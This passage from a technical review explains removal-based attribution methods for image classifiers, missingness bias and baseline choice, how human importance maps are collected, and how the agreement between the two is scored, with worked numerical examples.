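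Occlusion is slower than computing a gradient, which takes one backward pass. Moving a 16-pixel square across a 224 × 224 image in steps of 8 pixels takes 729 runs of the network. The result also depends on the size of the square, because a small one may leave enough of a feature for the network to recognise and a large one may cover several features.

Occlusion can also miss evidence that appears twice. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, show this with a tiny network that has two inputs, which can stand for two pixels:

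f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

Suppose both pixels are 1 in the image, and removing a pixel means setting it to 0.

| Pixels kept | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 |
| Only the second | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Removing either pixel alone leaves the score at 1, so occlusion gives each an influence of 0, although removing both drops the score to 0. The gradient is also 0, because the score has levelled off. The same could happen with a zebra if the stripes on either its neck or its flank were enough by themselves for a full score. Covering one square at a time would miss their influence because it never covers both areas at once.

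### Random combinations of regions

LIME, the method Boggust and colleagues used in their study of trucks and mopeds, removes several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. They make many copies of the image, grey out a random selection of superpixels in each, and run the classifier on all of them. Then they fit a linear function g that predicts the score from a list z′ of which superpixels are present (1) or greyed out (0):

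g(z′) = w₀ + Σ_i w_i z′_i

The fit minimises the squared errors, with more weight on copies that resemble the original image:

Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here z is the altered copy, D is its distance from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficient w_i is the influence of superpixel i. To make the explanation readable, Ribeiro and colleagues keep only a few superpixels, 10 in their photographic example. The score f can be a probability or a yes or no for the class, so LIME also works on a system that outputs only a class label.

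In the two-pixel example, LIME's result depends on σ. If a copy with one pixel removed has half the weight of the original and a copy with both removed has a quarter, LIME gives each pixel 1/3. A smaller σ moves the result towards 0, the value occlusion gives, and a larger σ moves it towards 1/2.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out that superpixels can't explain some classifier behaviour. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no single region explains the label, because the tint covers the whole image. A linear function may also fit badly when regions interact strongly, but researchers can measure the error on the altered copies and report it with the map.

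Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, do without superpixels and the linear fit. They start from a coarse grid, keep each cell with probability p, and enlarge the grid smoothly to the size of the image with a small random shift. Multiplying the image by this mask M darkens some areas and leaves others visible. A pixel's influence is the average score over the masks that keep it:

S(λ) = E[f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1]

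The masks are coarse because switching individual pixels on and off at random can make the score jump erratically, and because there are too many such masks to sample well. Enlarging the coarse masks smoothly leaves some pixels only partly darkened. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) makes clear that the average has this simple meaning only if one ignores the smooth enlargement.

Petsiuk and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on a photograph of several sheep, and it detected a cow as well as sheep. The map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep, possibly because the training data contained few black sheep. "Sheep" and "cow" each needed their own map, but the same masked images can be used to compute both.

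RISE gives a pixel that the network ignores the average score over all the masks, rather than zero. In the two-pixel example, if p is 1/2, both pixels get 1, because keeping either one guarantees the full score, and a third pixel that the network ignored would get 0.75. A RISE value is therefore informative only in comparison with others in the same map.

### Shapley values

Game theorists have a standard way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants, called the Shapley value. To apply it to an image, let v(S) be the class score when only the regions in the set S are present. If regions arrive one at a time, each changes the score by some amount, which depends on the regions already there. The Shapley value of region i is its average change over all possible orders of arrival:

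φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

M is the number of regions, and the sum runs over all sets S that do not include i. The first bracket is the share of orderings in which exactly the regions in S come before i.

With two pixels there are two orders. If the first pixel arrives first, it raises the score from 0 to 1. If it arrives second, the score is already 1 and it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

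φ₁ = ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 1) = ½

and the second pixel also gets one half. Together they account for the whole change in score, which occlusion missed.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods that approximate Shapley values. They consider explanations that give each feature a number and add the numbers up, as LIME does, and list three requirements. Local accuracy means that the numbers add up to the difference between the score for the input and the score with no features present. This is a version of the completeness requirement that Integrated Gradients meets. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets 0. Consistency means that if a classifier changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its number doesn't fall. Only Shapley values satisfy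 all three, but this result assumes that a definition of an absent feature has already been chosen.

Exact calculation requires a score for every set of regions. An image with 196 patches has about 10⁵⁹ sets, so SHAP has to work from a sample or exploit the network's structure. Kernel SHAP uses LIME's regression with different weights:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|)]

Here |z′| is the number of regions present and C(M, |z′|) is the number of sets of that size. The weight is infinite for the complete image and the empty one, so the linear function must match both scores exactly. In the two-pixel example, the function must equal 0 with neither pixel and 1 with both. Because the two pixels are symmetric, each has a coefficient of 1/2.

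Deep SHAP is faster but needs access to the network. It uses rules from DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) to combine Shapley values for small components of the network in a backward pass. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) describes another approach that needs only the scores. It uses Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the score comes from each region. It also samples more evenly, which halved the computing time compared with earlier methods.

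The definition of absence can change which pixels get credit. Suppose a classifier's score is the value of pixel x₁, and pixel x₂ equals x₁ in every image in the data, with 0 and 1 equally common. For an image with both pixels at 1, replacing absent pixels with 0 gives x₁ a Shapley value of 1 and x₂ a value of 0. Averaging the score over images that match the visible pixels instead gives each pixel 0.25, because seeing x₂ reveals x₁. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes both definitions and notes that replacing absent pixels with independently drawn values gives the same result as the matching average only if the features are independent, which neighbouring pixels seldom are. The matching average is awkward for measuring feature alignment because it can credit a pixel that the classifier never used.

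### Searching for the smallest sufficient set

Instead of giving every pixel a number, a search can look for the smallest set of pixels that preserves the prediction:

minimise |S| subject to v(S) ≥ t

The threshold t might be 90% of the original score. There are too many sets to try them all, so a typical search repeatedly removes the pixel whose removal lowers the score least, stopping before the score falls below t. The remaining pixels are sufficient, and removing any one of them would push the score below t, but a different search might find a smaller set.

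One can also look for the smallest set of pixels whose removal destroys the prediction. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) cites two related searches. Dhurandhar and colleagues looked for minimal regions of radiology images that were necessary for a classification of autism, while Fong and Vedaldi used optimisation to learn a mask that lowers the class score as much as possible. In the two-pixel example, either pixel alone is sufficient for the prediction, so both must be removed to destroy it.

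| Method | First pixel | Second pixel | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0 | 0 | Loss of score when only this pixel is removed |
| LIME, with the weights above | 1/3 | 1/3 | Slope of a linear fit near the image |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | Average change over all orders of arrival |
| RISE, p = 1/2 | 1 | 1 | Average score when this pixel is kept |
| Smallest sufficient set | Sufficient alone | Sufficient alone | Whether the remaining pixels preserve the score |

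All five results are correct calculations on the same network, but they differ because the methods measure different things. A researcher can test whether a classifier needs a hospital's mark on an X-ray by covering the mark, or whether the mark is enough by itself by covering everything else. If the mark and the disease are each enough for the classification, the mark will have no measured effect in the first test and a large one in the second.

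*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that the question of which of two conflicting maps is correct usually has no answer until one specifies such choices. It cites Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Some disagreement can still come from error. LIME, RISE and most versions of SHAP use random samples, so a map based on too few may change when the program runs again.

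### A masked image is still an image

All these methods assume that a masked image contains less information than the original and is otherwise an ordinary input. But black squares are visible shapes, and a classifier trained on complete photographs may respond to them. In an example from Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier may label an oval area of a photograph on a plain background as a "balloon". The change in score then reflects both the lost information and the classifier's response to a strange image.

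Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias. They blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and classified the results with ResNet-50. The model labelled a photograph of a flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. When they removed half of each image in the dataset at random, predictions shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was missing, most changed predictions had little to do with the original class. Predictions changed quickly even when the least relevant patches were removed first, so lost evidence is unlikely to be the main cause.

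The bias also affects the maps. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight replacement colours and compared the most important regions for all 28 pairs of colours. The regions matched little more than randomly chosen ones would. Changing the colour could therefore change the result of comparing these maps with human annotations.

Medical classifiers show a similar shift. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found that a transformer trained on brain scans changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. Masking also shifted its answers towards "healthy" in general. Part of that shift would be reasonable if masking often hid the tumour, but the shift persisted when they left the central patches, which were most likely to contain a tumour, unmasked.

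They measure the bias by comparing how often each class is predicted with and without masking:

bias = D_KL(class frequencies with masking ‖ class frequencies without masking)

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same. If a classifier classifies half of the complete scans as healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. The measure compares only the overall proportions of classes, so a classifier that assigned classes to masked scans at random, in the original proportions, would have a bias of 0.

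### Choosing a baseline

Black is a common baseline because an input near zero seems neutral, but a network's output also depends on the constants it contains and the images it was trained on. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) replaced whole images with various baselines and found that the network still confidently predicted a class for most of these baselines. An image that looks empty to a person can therefore contain evidence for a class.

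A good baseline should remove information without making the image too unfamiliar. Picard and colleagues measured information removal by the fall in the logits, and unfamiliarity by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among the fixed baselines they tested, those that removed more information also produced less familiar images. Blurring, for example, avoids sharp artificial edges, but Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred area from its surroundings.

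The choice of baseline also affects comparisons between attribution methods. A common test, deletion, removes pixels in the order an attribution map ranks them and records how fast the classifier's score falls. Picard and colleagues applied it to more than 15 methods on ResNet-50, using 11 baselines that included constant colours, noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the baseline. The reverse test, insertion, adds pixels to an image made entirely of the baseline. Its rankings were more stable, but about 80% of its score came from highly unfamiliar images, so the stability is weak evidence that the rankings are right.

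The conflict exists even in a linear classifier. Setting pixel i to 0 changes the score by its weight times its value, w_i x_i. Adding random noise instead changes it by an amount that depends on w_i and the noise but not on x_i. Picard and colleagues prove that when deletion uses a zero baseline on a linear model, occlusion, RISE, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients are optimal. With uniform noise, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal instead.

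Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For white digits on a black background, black is sensible because it means no ink. Choosing a reference is harder for pathology slides. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) reports that zero values can be unfamiliar to the network and that the average slide resembles the dominant class. For slides with a tumour, it uses patches from slides without one. The map then shows what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue. This is narrower than showing what the classifier used, but it is often what a pathologist would want to know. The method's maps are clearer, which is evidence that they are plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to the classifier.

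### More natural ways to remove a region

One remedy is to fill the gap with realistic content from a generative model, a program that produces new images. A grey square on a lawn would become more grass. Picard and colleagues object that this fails when the classifier relies on the background. Suppose it identifies huskies by snow. The generator replaces any snow that is removed with more snow, so the score hardly changes. It also fills the gap left by a removed dog with snow, which adds to the evidence the classifier uses. In-filling can therefore hide the kind of mismatch that a study of feature alignment is meant to find.

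Picard and colleagues instead construct a baseline for each network by searching for an image that makes all inputs to the final layer close to 0 while keeping the overall mix of coarse and fine detail typical of photographs. In their tests, this baseline gave a better compromise between removing information and staying familiar than the others did. But the search may not find the best image, and inserting pieces of the baseline into a photograph can still create unnatural boundaries.

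Another remedy is to train the classifier on masked images, so that they are no longer unusual inputs. Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed at random, and its predictions became much more stable under masking. But retraining produces a different classifier, which may use other features. The retrained classifier's map is good evidence about the original only if both rely on the same features. This is less of a problem for developers who train with masks from the start and deploy that version.

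A vision transformer can process an image with patches removed rather than painted over, because software can drop the tokens for those patches and run the network on the rest. Jain and colleagues tested this on the small transformer ViT-S. Its predictions stayed spread across the classes, and it usually kept its original prediction even after losing large parts of the image. When its prediction changed, the new class tended to be related to the old one (the flatworm became a "sea slug"). LIME no longer needed a replacement colour, so its maps could not vary with that colour. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows further examples that transformers classified correctly with tokens dropped, while ResNet-50 misclassified the masked versions.

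Dropping tokens probably causes some missingness bias, since a network trained only on complete sets of patches has not learned to handle incomplete ones, although *Token-Based Detection* says it causes none. Sridhar and colleagues tried a related change on medical images, blocking attention to the missing patches, but a much simpler correction of the classifier's output often left less bias. Dropping tokens also can't isolate anything smaller than a patch.

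Their correction, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear function to its logits z:

corrected logits = Wz + b

MCal fits W and b so that the corrected output for a masked image matches the network's original output for the complete image. With two classes, this requires fitting only six numbers. MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining did, although retraining did best on at least one of the three medical image datasets. On brain scans, MCal also improved LIME's and SHAP's rankings of image regions, judged by whether the top regions alone preserved the network's confidence.

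If masking hides the tumour, "healthy" may be the right response to what remains, but MCal is still trained towards the original answer, "tumour". It can therefore correct for some of the real loss of information along with the artefact. MCal also needs logits, which commercial systems may not provide. People without access to logits can still repeat the test with several baselines, as Shrikumar and colleagues suggest for DeepLIFT, and be suspicious of regions that matter under only one of them.

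## How do we learn which parts of an image people consider relevant?

Researchers have to infer which parts of an image people consider relevant from what people do, because they can't compute gradients or propagate relevance through a person's visual system as they can through a network. They can ask people to mark the relevant parts, record where people look, or hide parts of the image and test whether people still recognise it. These methods can produce very different importance maps, because people sometimes look at things they don't use, use things they don't mention, and mark parts they don't need.

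### Boxes and outlines

The easiest human importance maps to obtain are existing annotation masks. Annotators draw boxes around objects so that developers can train programs to locate them, and researchers reuse the boxes to check classifiers, as Boggust and colleagues did with trucks and mopeds. A box nearly always contains some background. A ball fills about 79% of the tightest square around it, but a fishing rod held diagonally fills almost none of its box. A classifier that relied on the water behind the rod could therefore appear to rely on the rod.

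An outline along the object's edge excludes the background but, like a box, gives every pixel inside it the same value, so it shows where the object is but not which parts people use to recognise it. Neither outlines nor boxes work well for classes that aren't single objects. "Desert" describes a whole picture, and an office differs from a dining room mainly in its combination of furniture and smaller objects.

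In medicine, experts such as radiologists outline a finding, for example a nodule on a chest X-ray. Experts can disagree about whether there is a finding and where it ends. Even small differences at the edge can change the outlined area considerably. If two radiologists draw circles with radii of 10 and 12 millimetres around the same nodule, the smaller circle covers only 69% of the larger. Researchers who combine the drawings must choose between the area that everyone marked, the area that anyone marked and a majority vote, and this choice can decide whether a classifier's map counts as a match. Healthy scans have nothing to outline, and even when there is a finding, the outline leaves out evidence that an expert may use without marking it, such as a comparison with the other lung.

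### Clicks that help a partner

In *What are the visual features underlying human versus machine vision?*, Linsley, Eberhardt and colleagues (2017) devised an online game called Clicktionary to find out which parts of an object matter most. One player, the teacher, sees a photograph of 300 × 300 pixels, and the other, the student, sees a blank square. The teacher drags the mouse across the photograph to uncover patches of 18 × 18 pixels on the student's screen until the student types the right name, such as "dog". Pairs compete to use as few patches as possible. Once the teacher starts, patches keep appearing under the cursor, each close to the one before, so teachers can't scatter them over the picture and have to choose their starting point carefully.

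In the game used by Linsley and colleagues, 46 people played with one set of 100 ImageNet photographs and 14 with another. A pixel's importance is the average number of patches that covered it. When the players were split into random halves, the two halves' importance maps had a rank correlation of 0.88 for the first set and 0.79 for the second. On ten extra photographs that both groups saw, the correlation between the groups was 0.55. Pairs who needed fewer patches agreed with each other more and produced more concentrated maps, so the result depends partly on skill at the game.

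Pairing players was too slow to cover more than a few hundred images. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) therefore replaced the student with a neural network in a new game, ClickMe. The player sees the name of the class above the photograph and paints over the parts that are most informative for recognising it. The network tries to classify the image from those parts and a margin around them, with each painted patch of 14 × 14 pixels revealing 21 × 21 pixels. The round ends when the right class is among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earn more points, and high scorers won prizes. 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Each photograph has about 2.4 maps on average, compared with up to 23 in Clicktionary, so ClickMe's data for any one photograph are much less reliable.

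Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, measure a pixel's importance as the probability that a ClickMe player clicks on it. If three out of four players painted over a dog's ear, the ear has an importance of 0.75. They split the players in half at random 1,000 times, and the two halves' importance maps had an average rank correlation of 0.66.

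Players with a network partner might learn to select the regions that help networks recognise an object rather than those that help people. Linsley and colleagues think this unlikely, because ClickMe maps correlated strongly with Clicktionary maps of the same photographs. They also kept the maps from the 47% of rounds in which the network never recognised the object, so the collection isn't limited to regions that led the network to the right answer.

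Players usually painted the faces of animals, even of snakes, whose faces are not prominent. On vehicles, they favoured the front and parts such as engines, cockpits and wheels. Fel and colleagues add that players often chose the part that makes an object usable, such as the spade of a shovel, and included less of the surroundings than networks did.

The rules of the game probably encourage some of these habits. Players already know the class, so their maps show what they think will help someone else recognise the object. They also stop once their partner has understood. If a face is enough for "dog", players don't paint the hind legs, although the legs might have been enough too. A low value therefore means only that players did not choose that pixel. A classifier that recognised dogs by their hind legs would match these maps poorly, even though few people would consider hind legs a shortcut.

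### Where people look

The eye sees fine detail only in a small central area, so people keep moving their eyes to bring different parts of a picture into it. An eye tracker records each pause, called a fixation. Software then places a blurred spot at every fixation, with more weight for longer ones, and adds the spots up:

G(p) = Σ_f t_f exp(−‖p − p_f‖² / 2σ²)

Here G(p) is the importance of pixel p, t_f is the duration of fixation f, p_f is its position, and σ sets the width of the spot.

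Gaze doesn't depend on people's opinions about what matters, so it may pick up evidence that they don't know they use. But people tend to look at the centre of a picture and at conspicuous objects, even when those objects are irrelevant to the task. Clicks also cluster in the centre, where photographers usually place their subject. Fel and colleagues tested this by using one average ClickMe map as a guess for every photograph. Only half of the 84 networks they tested had attribution maps that matched the players' maps better than this average did.

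Where people look also depends on their task. Many gaze recordings come from people looking at pictures with no particular aim, and Linsley and colleagues found that Clicktionary maps did not correlate with measures of what stands out in a picture. Gaze is more informative when people have to find a detail. Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, describe an experiment by Rong and colleagues in which people told apart two very similar species of bird. Their gaze marked the distinguishing feature more precisely than attribution maps did.

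A fixation shows where a person's eyes pointed, not what they took in. People can recognise an object in a picture shown for a tenth of a second, which is too short for their eyes to move to a second spot.

### What people need to see

Recognition tests measure which parts of an image are enough for people to recognize what it shows, without relying on what they say or where they look. Linsley and colleagues used one to compare ClickMe with Salicon, a collection of maps from people who moved a mouse over pictures as a substitute for eye tracking. They gave 120 online workers 550 milliseconds to decide whether a photograph showed an animal, with all but the most important pixels hidden. Half the workers saw the pixels that ClickMe maps ranked highest, and the other half saw those that Salicon maps ranked highest. Accuracy reached its maximum in the ClickMe group when 40% of the important pixels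 were visible, which was about 6% of the image, but in the Salicon group only when the whole image was visible.

The result is good evidence that the clicked regions are enough to detect an animal. It is weaker evidence that ClickMe identifies the relevant regions in general, because players prefer to click on animal faces, and a face may be the quickest way to detect an animal. Telling a border collie from another sheepdog might require other parts of the dog.

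An older technique called Bubbles derives the map from a recognition test. Researchers repeatedly show people an image through randomly placed holes and record whether they recognise it. A pixel gets a high value if people tend to recognise the image when that pixel is visible. RISE does much the same with a classifier, but uses the class score instead of right and wrong answers.

In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) made Bubbles maps for 40 photographs. They made 50 versions of each photograph by covering it in grey and cutting 20 soft-edged holes at random positions. Participants saw a version for 100 milliseconds and then chose between two objects, such as a dog and a bird. The experiment used about 36,000 answers, or 900 per photograph. At that rate, maps for all the ClickMe photographs would require about 177 million answers. Small holes may also separate features that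 people only use in combination.

The same study tested object outlines by removing the background from 40 photographs. People chose the right object 93% of the time, but the photographs they found difficult were often different from those they found difficult with the background intact (the correlation between the two sets of accuracies was only 0.38). When people saw regions from the Bubbles maps instead, accuracy was lower (83% at one setting), but the correlation rose to 0.56. Muzellec and colleagues conclude that the object alone poorly explains how people recognise it. The low correlation might instead arise because removing the background makes some objects easier to see, such as a camouflaged bird. In that case, the background makes recognition harder without being evidence for any class. Accuracy of 93% also leaves little variation between photographs to correlate.

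*MAPS* starts from the fact that attribution methods cannot be applied to people. This is true of gradients, but Bubbles is in effect a removal method for people, and there the obstacle is the number of trials. Muzellec and colleagues try to avoid the trials by borrowing a map from a network:

1. Find the network whose accuracy on each photograph best matches people's accuracy.
2. Calculate its attribution maps and keep only the highest-ranked pixels of each photograph.
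3. Check whether accuracy on these masked photographs follows people's accuracy on the intact ones.

To choose the attribution method, they compared 12 of them on 11 networks, and a smoothed gradient did best. They then showed 56 people photographs masked with maps from either the smoothed gradient or the worst method. With the smoothed-gradient maps, people were right 84% of the time when only 5% of the pixels were visible, and did better than with Bubbles regions. The correlation with accuracy on intact photographs was also higher than for Bubbles, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

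The borrowed maps save a lot of work and show which parts of an image are enough for people to recognise the object. But they can't replace human importance maps in a study of feature alignment, because they come from a classifier. Suppose a network recognises zebras by the flank, while people usually recognise them by the neck. People shown only the flank will still answer "zebra", so the network's map will pass the test even though people normally rely on the neck.

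### Whether people know what they use

In *Dissonance Between Human and Machine Understanding*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2019) tested people's judgement of relevance directly. They divided 300 ImageNet photographs into segments and asked online workers to select the segments that mattered for recognising the object. The researchers also ranked the segments by their SHAP values for several networks. Other workers then saw the segments one at a time, in the order ranked by either people or a network, and tried to name the object. The study involved 377 workers.

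The order people chose did not always lead to the fastest recognition. For a kimono, people chose pieces of the garment, while the networks also ranked the wearers' faces and hands highly. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may use more of the surroundings than they realise, but say that this needs further experiments. Müller and colleagues object that people who are asked for the segments most relevant to an object will pick the whole object first, whether or not they use all of it. Repetition may also matter, because a second piece of the same cloth adds little to the first, whereas a hand shows that somebody is wearing it. Alternating between cloth and hands could therefore lead to faster recognition, even if cloth is the best single clue.

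### Different records of the same images

Müller and colleagues compared relevant regions from several sources in one experiment. They used 60 photographs of six kinds of scene and hid all but the most important 5% of each. Some regions came from an earlier study, in which 25 people drew a shape around the most relevant area and also deliberately looked at relevant areas while classifying the photographs. Their gaze was therefore closer to pointing than to ordinary viewing. The other regions came from two attribution methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over whole segments. The researchers applied both methods to a ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, that they had trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene.

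In the stricter of two classification experiments, 24 people saw a label followed by an image region and decided whether the two matched. Wrong labels always named the most similar class, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The network received the same regions and had to choose among all 365 classes.

| Source of the region | People's errors: objects | People's errors: indoor scenes | People's errors: landscapes | Network, objects: right class in top five |
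|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 10.4% | 80% |
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 15.0% | 30% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 19.4% | 50% |

People did about equally well with drawn regions and gaze regions, which overlapped considerably. The network did much better with the drawn ones. Müller and colleagues suspect that the network had trouble with the scattered blobs in the gaze regions. That would fit the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found, since black filled the rest of each image. Drawn regions also helped the network more than regions from its own attribution maps (80% versus 50%), but that is a difference of only six of the 20 object photographs.

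On indoor scenes, the network's top five predictions never included the right class, regardless of where the region came from. People did far better, but they had a 50% chance of guessing correctly. How useful an attribution method was to people depended on the kind of image. Grad-CAM regions were as useful as human ones for offices and dining rooms, but for lighthouses and windmills they often showed the lower part and left out the more distinctive top.

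Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, used more kinds of human data, but for only 25 photographs. In three new tasks, 4,050 people rated how recognisable small patches were, judged whether a red dot had moved, or reproduced the position of a dot from memory. Gaze maps for free viewing, a search for an object and a search for conspicuous areas came from an existing dataset. The three kinds of gaze map correlated with each other at 0.72 to 0.86, but with the maps from the memory task at only 0.14 to 0.17. Landmarks help people remember a position whether or not they help to identify an object, so a map of "human attention" does not always show which parts of an image are relevant to a class.

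Langlois and colleagues then combined the six human maps into one that captured as much of their shared variation as possible, and compared it with attribution maps from a range of networks. The highest correlation, 0.71, came from applying a smoothed version of guided backpropagation to AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The attribution method explained 36% of the variation in how well network maps matched human ones, and the design of the network explained 25%. However, guided backpropagation maps barely change with the chosen class, so their match with human maps may come from edges and objects that stand out in any task.

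They then used masking to test the networks' maps on people and the human maps on networks. In the first test, 3,600 people briefly saw photographs masked with a network's map, either for the same photograph or for a different one, and chose the words that best described the picture. Participants did better when the map was for the same photograph. Networks also stayed closer to their original predictions when the researchers masked a photograph with its own human map instead of another photograph's. Using another photograph's map controls for a general preference for the centre. But such a map will often miss the object, so almost any map that covers the object should pass the test.

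### How much agreement to expect

People's importance maps differ, so even a classifier that relied on exactly the same features as people would not match a human map perfectly. Researchers therefore compare a classifier's score with a noise ceiling, which is based on how well people's maps match each other. Fel and colleagues divide the correlation between a network's map and the human map by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two halves of the ClickMe players. A network with a correlation of 0.33 would score 50%.

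This ceiling is probably too low. Each half of the players produces a noisier map than the whole group, and the correlation between halves contains noise from both sides, while a network's map can be the same every time. Muzellec and colleagues use a formula that allows for this when they compare accuracies. It first estimates the reliability R of the whole group from the correlation r between halves:

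R = 2r / (1 + r)

The ceiling for a comparison between a and b is then √(R_a × R_b), where R is the reliability, which is 1 for a network that always gives the same result. If the formula also holds approximately for maps, an r of 0.66 gives a reliability of 0.80 and a ceiling of 0.89. The network with a correlation of 0.33 would then reach 37% of the ceiling. Dividing every correlation by the same ceiling changes how far the networks appear to be from people, but not their ranking.

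A high noise ceiling shows that people are consistent, but they may be consistent for reasons unrelated to the class. For example, if everyone clicks near the centre, the two halves will agree. In the study by Langlois and colleagues, each human measure was fairly consistent, with correlations between halves of 0.63 to 0.92, yet the memory maps and gaze maps of the same photographs had little in common. A classifier could therefore approach the noise ceiling for one kind of human map and be far below it for another.

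## How is the match between the two maps scored?

A feature alignment score is a single number for how well an attribution map matches a human importance map. Some scores are high when the attribution map covers the whole object, others when its strongest pixel lies on the object or when it ranks all the pixels in the right order. These scores can differ widely on the same pair of maps, as the example below shows. Each number in the grid is the influence of one pixel in a 5 × 5 image on the class score, and an annotator marked the six bold pixels as the object.

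| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0 | **8** | **7** | **1** | 0 |
| Row 3 | 0 | **6** | **3** | **1** | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 |

According to this map, the classifier relied mainly on the left side of the object and on something in the bottom right corner, perhaps a photographer's watermark.

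### Overlap between two regions

The annotation has only a yes or no for each pixel, while the map has graded values. To compare them as regions, researchers choose a threshold and keep the pixels above it. For plain gradients, Bang and colleagues set the threshold one standard deviation above the map's mean. In the example that is 1.6 + 2.8 = 4.4, which leaves five pixels, three of them on the object.

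With G for the set of pixels the annotator marked and S for the set the map marks, Boggust and colleagues define three scores:

intersection over union (IoU) = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S| = 3/8

ground-truth coverage = |G ∩ S| / |G| = 3/6

saliency coverage = |G ∩ S| / |S| = 3/5

Ground-truth coverage is the share of the object that the map marks, so a map that marked the entire image would score 1. Saliency coverage is the share of the marked pixels that lie on the object, and a map that marked a single pixel of the object would score 1. IoU penalises both kinds of mismatch. The three are linked by

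1 / IoU = 1 / (ground-truth coverage) + 1 / (saliency coverage) − 1

so IoU can never exceed the lower of the two coverages. By itself it doesn't show which of them is low. If a map marks a fifth of the object and nothing else, its IoU is 0.2. If it marks the whole object and four times as much background, its IoU is also 0.2.

All three scores depend on the threshold:

| Pixels kept | Number | IoU | Ground-truth coverage | Saliency coverage |
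|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | 8 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Above the mean | 6 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One standard deviation above the mean | 5 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Two standard deviations above the mean | 2 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 |

On photographs of vehicles, Boggust and colleagues found that stricter thresholds lowered IoU and ground-truth coverage but raised saliency coverage, as happens when the strongest pixels lie on the object. In the example, the strongest pixel is in the corner, so a stricter threshold lowers saliency coverage too. Boggust and colleagues advise against comparing scores that come from different threshold rules.

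No threshold rule is clearly right. Bang and colleagues chose one standard deviation after looking at their maps, because the mean kept too much and two standard deviations often kept too little. Another option is to keep exactly as many pixels as the annotator marked. *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with electrical signals rather than images, argues that IoU then measures how well the map locates the region, not how many points the threshold lets through.

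### The strongest pixel

The pointing game needs no threshold. In *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) count a hit if the map's highest value lies on an object of the chosen class and a miss otherwise. The score is the share of hits for each class, averaged over the classes. Because some of the maps they compared were very coarse, they also counted points up to 15 pixels outside the object as hits.

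The example is a miss in the pointing game because the map's highest value, 9, is in the corner, even though 26 of the map's 40 units of influence lie on the object. One noisy pixel can therefore decide the result for an image, though this matters less when the score is averaged over thousands of images. On the other hand, the pointing game doesn't penalise a map for highlighting only part of the object, such as a dog's face.

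This difference can reverse a comparison between attribution methods. Zhang, Lin and colleagues tested two versions of Excitation Backprop, which passes the class signal down through a network's positive connections only. The contrastive version also subtracts the map for "not this class", which leaves the most distinctive part of the object. Using GoogleNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on the PASCAL VOC photographs, compared with 79.3% for the plain version. On ImageNet, they instead drew a box around the highlighted area and required an IoU of at least 0.5 with the annotated box. The contrastive version did worse on this test, failing on 57.0% of the photographs compared with 38.7% for the plain version.

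### Scores that use the whole map

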